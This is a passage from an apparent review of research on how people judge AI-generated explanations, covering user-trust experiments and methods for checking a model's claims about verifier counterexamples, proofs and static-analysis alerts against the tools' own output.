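The researchers also ran a regression that allowed for differences between people and between problems. It gave a p-value of 0.017 for the 11-point gap, while a simple comparison of the counts gives about 0.12. For the 7-point gap, even the regression gave 0.156. The arguments against an answer may well have helped, but a larger study could easily find no effect.

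### Why no explanation had the highest false trust

According to the paper, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing only the answer. But in the published figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. The one-sided explanation led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but it raised their acceptance of right answers by 14 points, so a larger share of the answers they accepted were right.

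The researchers suggest in a footnote that people who saw only the answer knew too little to tell whether it was correct. That is plausible, but it implies that the explanations gave readers some useful information. The differences in false trust are well within the margin of error, so the data don't firmly support either order.

People who saw arguments for and against and people who saw the answer alone both accepted 110 of 192 answers, but with the arguments, seven fewer of those were wrong. The summary of the trace also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than no explanation did, by smaller margins, although the paper describes the arguments for and against as the only condition that did both. The full trace matched the arguments for and against on accuracy.

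False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong, so a more accurate model reduces it even if readers get no better at spotting errors. If only one answer in ten had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust for the one-sided explanation would have been 0.1 × 0.58 / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 0.74), or about 8%. People would still have accepted 58% of the wrong answers.

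Participants' helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped them judge the answer correctly. They rated 83% of the one-sided explanations as helpful, compared with 57% of the reasoning traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. They gave these ratings after their verdicts, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

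One published example suggests how arguments against an answer might help readers. The answer to a calculus problem was right, and the argument against it listed mistakes that somebody could have made, such as computing one integral as −1 instead of 1, but identified none in the solution. An attentive reader could take the lack of a concrete objection as a sign that the answer was right. The study did not test whether people read the arguments this way.

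### Sources and contradictions

A larger experiment found a similar pattern with trivia. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions and a fictional assistant's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
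|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when they saw only the answer, because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study. The overall rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but comparing the rows is still useful.

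An explanation raised the acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5, close to the 14 and 4 points for the one-sided explanation in the Arizona State experiment. False trust, calculated from the table, fell from 54% without an explanation to 51% with one. Both experiments suggest that explanations make people more willing to accept the model's answers, especially the right ones. Accepted answers become slightly more reliable on average, but people also accept more wrong answers in total.

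Sources helped readers reject wrong answers more than explanations did. They cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. In comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of this benefit.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the answer to whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was "yes", but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People accepted 70% of the answers that were contradicted by their own explanations, compared with 83% when the wrong explanation was consistent. The gap may partly reflect the questions themselves, since only three had contradictory explanations.

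Asking the model follow-up questions may not help readers much. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people answered three questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

### What readers can infer from the wording

Models have some information about their own reliability that readers rarely see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's estimates of how likely an answer was to be right with the models' internal probabilities. The 301 participants saw explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o.

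The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50%, which is lower than a reader used to better performance would reasonably have expected.

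Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. An opening such as "I am not sure" made them less confident. When the researchers looked only at ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own final answers were no more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a good one. A programmer who learns that a diagnosis is uncertain may be in the same position, although they at least know to keep looking.

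### When checking is cheap

Explanations can reduce over-reliance, meaning accepting wrong answers, if they make errors easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this with mazes. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its route to the exit went through a wall.

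Some people saw only the suggested exit, and others saw the route highlighted on the maze. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones (50 × 50 squares). Mazes that size take a long time to solve, but it is easy to follow a coloured line until it hits a wall.

A third version gave the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"). This was no better than showing no explanation, presumably because following the words through the maze took so much effort. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

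Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On this view, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. The Arizona State results fit this account. People who said they immediately knew the answer judged 80% of the answers correctly without any explanation, compared with 47% for those who couldn't solve the problem. The first group was small, however.

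In the maze experiment, the highlighted route always showed the AI's actual mistake. A chatbot's fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis may give no visible sign of the error, because the false step reads just like the true ones. Even if every word is correct, a prose account of a 100-cycle trace is closer to a list of directions such as "left, up, right, up" than to a highlighted route.

### Programmers and wrong assertions

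*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, July 2026) provides the best evidence on programmers. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, saw short functions, each with a model-written postcondition. They had to decide whether each postcondition correctly described the function, assuming the function itself was right.

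They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but also accepted 51% of the incorrect ones. That acceptance rate is close to those in the Arizona State experiment, although here they had all the code they needed to check. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Neither general programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who did better.

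One function returns the values that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Its incorrect postcondition compares the result with a list that can still contain duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the postcondition requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the people who saw this postcondition noticed that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct one for the same function.

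Most postconditions came with a comment in plain English. Some comments matched the postcondition exactly, and others left out a condition, added one or did both. For the example above, a comment that left out a condition might say that the result is sorted but not that its values are unique.

Even exact comments did not make people significantly more accurate than no comment at all. An exact comment on a wrong postcondition is a faithful explanation of it, but the reader still has to compare it with the function. Comments that left something out were the most harmful:

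- With them, accuracy was 54%, compared with 63% without a comment. This difference may be due to chance.
- They led to significantly lower accuracy than exact comments (p = 0.037). This result is fairly weak because the researchers compared several kinds of comment without correcting for it.
- Average confidence was 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 without a comment (p = 0.005).

An incomplete comment may be hard to distrust because everything in it can be true. The same applies to an explanation that omits the bound of a bounded proof.

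The researchers also had ten other programmers think aloud through five tasks each. The programmers got 11 of their 50 verdicts wrong. They relied at least partly on intuition for 12 verdicts and got 7 of those wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. When they judged a postcondition incorrect, they had usually worked through an input on which it failed, mostly to confirm an existing suspicion.

A verifier's counterexample is an input of this kind, so its reader can start with the test that these programmers tended to try last. People may not do this in practice, since Mugnier and colleagues interviewed 14 Dafny users and only one reported working with counterexamples.

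The experiment shows that comments did little to help people find errors in code. It doesn't show how often people would notice an error in the comment itself, because no one was asked whether a comment matched its postcondition.

### Fourteen students with Dafny

Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, studied people working with an actual verifier. Fourteen master's students in Porto had 30 minutes for each of two Dafny problems, one with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) and one without. The researchers varied the order and which problem the students had ChatGPT for.

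The students averaged 17.39 out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it. All 14 passed with it, but only five passed without it. (The paper puts the improvement at 5.04 points, but the averages differ by 8.03, which is also the midpoint of its confidence interval.)

Seven students said they trusted ChatGPT's responses and seven said they didn't. Among those who trusted it, three said its code was accurate, and two said they could check its suggestions with Dafny. One valued its help with key concepts, and another felt they had no choice because they were too unsure of Dafny. Four students distrusted ChatGPT because it wrote invalid Dafny code, which was the most common reason, and two said it was overconfident when wrong.

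The researchers asked about trust only once, after the exercise, so the replies can't show whether students believed the right suggestions and rejected the wrong ones. One student scored 0 without ChatGPT and 19 with it but still distrusted it, perhaps because the final program did not verify. Another, who was tired, trusted it strongly because it fixed mistakes immediately. A third received a correct solution but didn't recognise it and asked for changes.

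Trusting ChatGPT because Dafny can check its output is sensible for code and proofs. It is less safe for contracts, because Dafny can't check whether a contract matches what the exercise asked for. Students scored lower on the tasks that required them to write the contract themselves. Dafny doesn't check explanations either. Twelve of the students pasted error messages into ChatGPT, in 43 of the 103 prompts, but nobody graded its explanations of the causes.

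Carreira and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT did not help students write better specifications in the B-method, another formal language. Students who trusted ChatGPT less produced better work, possibly because stronger students both write better specifications and spot more of the model's mistakes.

### Explanations of failed checks

Studies of error explanations have mostly recorded opinions. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025), developers rated a model's explanations of failed runs on a service that automatically builds and tests code. In 83% of ratings, they at least partly agreed that the explanation was accurate, and in 84%, that it contained nothing incorrect. These ratings don't show whether the developers overlooked errors, since overlooked errors would not have lowered them.

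*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) compared Python's own error messages with versions rewritten by a model. Participants found the rewritten messages more readable and less demanding, but the researchers warn that explanations may feel clearer without improving repairs. In the second SAFE experiment, redesigning the explanations hardly changed trust.

People can also fail to notice that one assistant is better than another. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana, 2024), 16 people used two GPT-4 assistants for tasks in PowerPoint and Excel. One assistant could draw on the software's documentation and gave more accurate instructions, but the participants did not recognise the difference. They often followed wrong instructions exactly.

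No published experiment seems to have given programmers wrong explanations of counterexamples, failed verifications or alerts and counted how many they caught. The closest result for proofs is much more encouraging than those of the general studies. Students in the LeanSide study could compare each restatement with their own line, and they recognized 83% of the unfaithful restatements.

The acceptance rates from exams and trivia therefore probably don't apply to someone who has the tool's report open. The finding most likely to carry over is that people catch errors when checking is easy. If it does, readers should catch false claims about content more often than false verdicts or diagnoses, which are harder to check. Nobody has tested this prediction.

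## How can an explanation be checked against the tool's report?

Readers can test most of an explanation if they have the tool's report and can rerun the tool. One way to do this has six steps:

1. Split the explanation into claims that are each true or false on their own.
2. Sort them into claims about content, verdict, diagnosis and fix.
3. Look up each content claim in the artifact.
4. Replay the artifact to see whether it supports the verdict.
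5. Turn each diagnosis into a change that removes the supposed cause, and rerun the tool.
6. Apply the fix, verify again, and compare the specification before and after.

A language model can help with the splitting and sorting, but ordinary software should do the lookups and reruns, because a model that misread the artifact once may misread it again.

### The x − 1 example, claim by claim

The chatbot's reply about `Pred` was "It fails because x may be negative; require x ≥ 0." The reply makes four claims. In the table, `assert` makes Dafny try to prove a condition, and `assume` makes Dafny accept it without proof.

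| Claim | Kind | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method violates its contract. | Verdict | Run it with x = 0. | True: it returns −1. |
| x can be negative. | Diagnosis | Put `assert x >= 0;` before the subtraction. | False: Dafny proves the assertion. |
| Negative values cause the failure. | Diagnosis | Put `assume x >= 0;` before the subtraction. | False: the method still fails. |
| Requiring x ≥ 0 fixes the method. | Fix | Add the requirement and verify again. | False: the method still fails. |

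The reply gives no values from the counterexample, so there is nothing to look up in step 3. That alone is a reason for suspicion. In the artifact, x = 0, which is not negative.

The correct diagnosis, that the precondition allows x to be 0, passes the same kind of test because Dafny accepts the method after `assume x != 0;`. The diagnosis "x is less than 10" also passes, because the method verifies after `assume x >= 10;`, so the reader also needs to try values that fit the diagnosis. With x = 5, the method returns 4, which is allowed, so "less than 10" is too broad.

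A rerun can still mislead in two ways. First, an assumption that contradicts the precondition, such as `assume x < 0;`, leaves no runs to check, so Dafny accepts anything. Adding `assert false;` after the assumption reveals this, because Dafny can prove that line only if no run reaches it. Second, a failure can have more than one cause, as when two signals must both be 1 and both are 0. Correcting only one signal leaves the failure in place. A rerun that still fails therefore shows that the suspected cause is not the whole cause, though it may still be part of it.

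### Replaying a counterexample

To check a verdict claim, the reader needs to know whether the program really goes wrong. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, 2026) describes Proof2Test, a tool that turns a verifier's counterexample into a test the programmer can run. Proof2Test works on Eiffel, a language with built-in contracts.

In one Proof2Test example, a function should return the largest number in an array, but its loop stops one element early. The solver's first counterexample was an array of 11,800 elements. Proof2Test queried the solver for further counterexamples until it had a small one, the array [0, 1], for which the function returns 0 instead of 1. The programmer can step through a test with this array in a debugger.

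The code violates its contract if the test fails, but the contract is usually too weak if the test passes. *A Failed Proof Can Yield a Useful Test* (2022) attributes all 12 cases in its experiment where the test passed to incomplete specifications. Becker and colleagues make the same distinction with their two replays.

Neither test can show that the solver is at fault. *Your Proof Fails?* (2015) describes a tool that can, by searching every path through the program, first for a violation of the contract and then for a contract that is too weak. If both searches finish without finding anything, the tool attributes the failure to the prover, and the engineer can add a lemma instead of looking for a bug. Many programs have too many paths for a full search, so the tool can search a smaller range of inputs instead. Finding nothing in that range makes a prover failure more likely for the full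 range but doesn't prove it.

### The same steps for traces, proofs and alerts

A reader can test a content claim about a trace by looking up the signal's value at the given cycle. If an explanation of the countdown circuit gives x as −1 after three cycles, the reader checks cycle 3 and finds that x is 0. The claim "the count always reaches −1 after four cycles" covers every run, so an engineer would test it by stating it as a new property and having the model checker search for a counterexample. To test a diagnosis such as "the stop signal stayed low in cycle 3", the engineer can force the signal high in that cycle and rerun the model checker.

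In Lean, a claim becomes a statement that needs its own proof. Suppose an explanation of the stuck goal 0 ≤ x − 1 says that the goal is false at x = 0 and would hold if x were at least 1. The two claims are:

```
example : ¬ (0 ≤ (0 : Int) - 1) := by omega
example (x : Int) (h : 1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x - 1 := by omega
```

A reader can check an explanation of why a Lean tactic failed by supplying whatever was supposedly missing. If, according to the explanation, `linarith` failed to prove 0 ≤ x·x because it lacked the fact that squares are not negative, the reader can supply that fact by writing `linarith [mul_self_nonneg x]`, and the proof goes through.

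LeanSide applies this to whole proofs. Guo and colleagues turn each assertion in a student's proof into a separate lemma, whose assumptions include those of the problem and the student's earlier declarations. Each lemma starts with a placeholder instead of a proof, so the later search for a proof is less likely to change what the student claimed. If the search fails, the claim remains unconfirmed, but it hasn't been shown to be false.

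If an explanation of an alert claims that a caller can pass 0, one run in which that happens is enough to confirm it. Confirming that every caller passes at least 1 requires a proof that covers all callers, which no number of successful test runs can replace.

### What the checks cost

Looking up a value takes almost no time or money. Huang and colleagues produced a test from a failed proof in less than half a second on average, across 20 Eiffel programs. Rodriguez and colleagues estimate that a round trip with a general model takes about ten seconds and costs about two cents. Checking an alert is much slower. According to Li and colleagues, EVIDENT, in which a model writes a small test program and Eva analyses it, takes about ten minutes and costs about 50 cents per alert.

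Checking a fix also takes little machine time, but verification alone can't show that the fix is what the programmer wants. Proof2Fix, a related tool from Huang's team, looks for patterns in counterexamples, generates changes to the code or the contract, and keeps those that verify. A session takes about a minute. The tool found at least one fix that verified for 66 of 80 failed proofs, but programmers approved a fix for only 30 of those 66.

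This is why the last step compares specifications. Weakening the postcondition of `Pred` to −1 ≤ y makes the method verify, and a simple text comparison would reveal the change. But forbidding all changes to the specification would be too strict, because requiring x ≥ 1 also changes it and may be the right repair. After that change, the programmer must reverify the callers, since one of them may pass 0. Zheng and colleagues similarly warn that a hardware patch can pass every available check and still alter behaviour that no check covers.

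### Claims that resist checking

Rerunning the tool can't establish what the designer intended. If an explanation of the countdown circuit includes the claim that "the counter was supposed to stop at 0", the trace shows only that it didn't. The property requires that x never be negative, but the engineer may have written the property wrongly. Evidence of the designer's intent would have to come from a design document or from the designer.

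Claims that something is impossible are also hard to confirm because, for example, a long series of failed repairs doesn't prove that no repair exists. Claims about importance, such as "the main problem is the precondition", may not be definitely true or false, since changing any one of the precondition, the postcondition or the subtraction would make `Pred` verify.

### Explanations written by fixed rules

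A program can also write the explanation by filling values from the artifact into prepared sentences. In *A Language for Explaining Counterexamples*, Moreira and Campos (2024) designed a small language for doing this with output from the model checker NuSMV.

Their example is a washing machine. The property says that in every state, either the error code is 0 or the machine is in its error state:

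```
AG (error = 0 | state = errorState)
```

`AG` means "in every state of every run", and the vertical bar means "or". NuSMV's counterexample has three states. The relevant values are:

| State | load | state | error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.1 | empty | startingPhase | 0 |
| 31.2 | overloaded | errorState | 4 |
| 31.3 | loaded | beginDoorCheck | 4 |

NuSMV prints only the values that change, so its output omits the last 4. A person or language model reading the output has to carry the value forward from state 31.2.

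The explanation program needs two files that people write in advance. One pairs property patterns with sentence templates. The pattern that fits here covers any property of the form "always, this equals that or this equals that". The other translates formal expressions into phrases, for example `state = errorState` into "the current state is the error state".

The program replaces each E token in the templates with part of the property, each S token with a state or one of its values, and each DSE token with a phrase from the second file. For example, `{S}{1,invert,sv}` means "the name of the first state, counting from the end", which is 31.3. Other tokens look up `error` and `state` in that state.

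The resulting explanation states the rule in words, then reports that neither condition holds in state 31.3, where the error code is 4 and the state is `beginDoorCheck`. If no pattern fits the property, the program prints a message saying so.

This is all correct but leaves out the most interesting part of the trace. The machine detects an excessive load and enters the error state with code 4. After someone removes part of the load, the machine leaves the error state but keeps the code. The machine may be wrong not to reset the code, or the property may be too strict about when the code has to be 0. A template could describe this sequence only if its author had anticipated it.

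### How far templates can be trusted

Rodriguez and colleagues call template systems inflexible, because someone has to write new templates for each new type of certificate. These systems can also produce false explanations, although Rodriguez and colleagues call them faithful by construction. In Moreira and Campos's examples, the washing-machine property matches two templates. The program used one of them. With their phrase file, the other would have produced the explanation that the path ends with the machine in its error state and a nonzero error code. That explanation is false, because the machine is in `beginDoorCheck` at that point, and if it were in the error state, the property would hold.

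Templates guarantee only that the inserted values come directly from the artifact and that the same input always produces the same text. A reviewer can also test a template on many traces before anyone relies on it, whereas a language model may make a new mistake in each explanation. Moreira and Campos had not yet tested their explanations on users.

### The Bosch study

At least one study has tested rule-generated explanations with professional engineers. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) tried their own tool with 13 engineers at Bosch who knew some formal methods. The engineers had to find out why the requirements for a system's parts did not guarantee the requirements for the whole.

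The engineers first worked with raw model checker output for an airbag system. They then watched a video about the tool and used one of its explanations for a power steering system. The explanation translated the conflicting requirements into structured English, named the components they belonged to, and marked the faulty state in the trace. It also showed that one control channel was "Passive" in the third state and should have been "Master".

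| Engineers who … (of 13) | Raw output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| found the result easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| identified all the inconsistent components | 8 | 10 |
| identified all the inconsistent requirements | 4 | 9 |
| gave the right reason | 4 | 11 |
| gave a correct fix | 4 | 9 |

The improvement is large, but the design can't show how much of it came from the explanations. The study had no control group, and everyone saw the explanation second, after practising on a similar task. The participants also knew they were evaluating a tool developed by colleagues, which may have made their opinions more favourable.

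Other features of the study put the explanations at a disadvantage. Seven of the 13 engineers considered the power steering system difficult, compared with two for the airbag system. The researchers had also highlighted the inconsistent requirements in the raw output, which the model checker doesn't do itself. Since both the raw output and the explanations marked these requirements, the gain probably came more from readable wording than from showing engineers where the inconsistency was.

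The explanations didn't solve the problem of changing a specification to express the intended behaviour. One participant commented that this was still hard even with the root cause identified. Only four of the 13 participants were inclined to use the tool in their own projects, mostly because it did not fit their existing software.

### Which design prevents which error?

Systems that use language models have borrowed some of this discipline. Each design prevents some kinds of error and leaves others:

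| Design | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Copy names from the artifact | Misspelled and invented names | Names in the wrong role, omissions, wrong text around the names |
| Show the explainer only the formal output | Restatements that drift towards what the author meant | Errors in the formal output, messages at the wrong level of detail |
| Link sentences to evidence | Nothing directly, but false content claims become easier to spot | Links that don't support the sentence, false alarms explained as real |
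| Let the model set up a check and the tool decide | Dismissals based only on a convincing argument | Badly built checks, false alarms that the tool can't rule out |
| Use fixed templates | Invented values | Mistakes by the template's author, anything the templates don't cover |

Copying and templates don't help with diagnosis, but they take little effort and address content errors, so there is little reason to let a model retype a state name or a signal value.

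Hiding the author's words is useful for finding out what a formal statement means. In LeanSide, however, most of the misrepresented steps went wrong during translation into Lean, before the restricted translator received any input. The restriction also removes context the explainer needs to tell a student what is missing. A system could use a restricted explainer for the restatement and another with full context for the advice.

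Links to evidence help only if readers follow them. Johnson and colleagues keep the analyser's original message beside SAFE's explanation so that users can compare them. SAFE also takes the weakness's name from a standard catalogue, not from the model, and lists the files and rules the model read. This list confirms which files the model opened, but not whether it interpreted them correctly. SAFE can automatically check whether an explanation has all the required sections, but not whether their content is true.

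The evidence is strongest for letting the tool decide. Li and colleagues compared four versions of EVIDENT on the same 200 alerts, using GPT-5.5 in each:

| Inputs to the flagged code | Checks on the test program | Who decides | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | False alarms dismissed (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | No | Eva | 9 | 116 |
| Full range of the type | No | Eva | 1 | 99 |
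| Full range of the type | Yes | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 98 |
| Full range of the type | Yes | Eva | 0 | 102 |

Although Eva is a sound analyser, its analysis still led to nine bugs being dismissed when the model could choose the inputs. In eight of these cases, the model had excluded the values that triggered the bug. Requiring the full range of inputs recovered eight of the nine bugs. The further checks on the test program recovered the last one, but one bug is too few to show how much these checks help in general.

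The drawback is that 58 of the 160 false alarms stayed on the list in the full version. In 22 of them, the code contained the necessary safety check, but Eva couldn't prove that it was sufficient. In 21, the test program used simplified versions of other functions, which could omit a limit that the real functions enforce.

The same division of labour would suit diagnoses. For `Pred`, a program would insert x = 0 and y = −1 into the explanation. The model would propose that the precondition allows 0 and would have to supply `assume x != 0;` as a test. Dafny would run the test, and the reader would see the result next to the claim. The programmer would still have to decide whether 0 should be a legal input.
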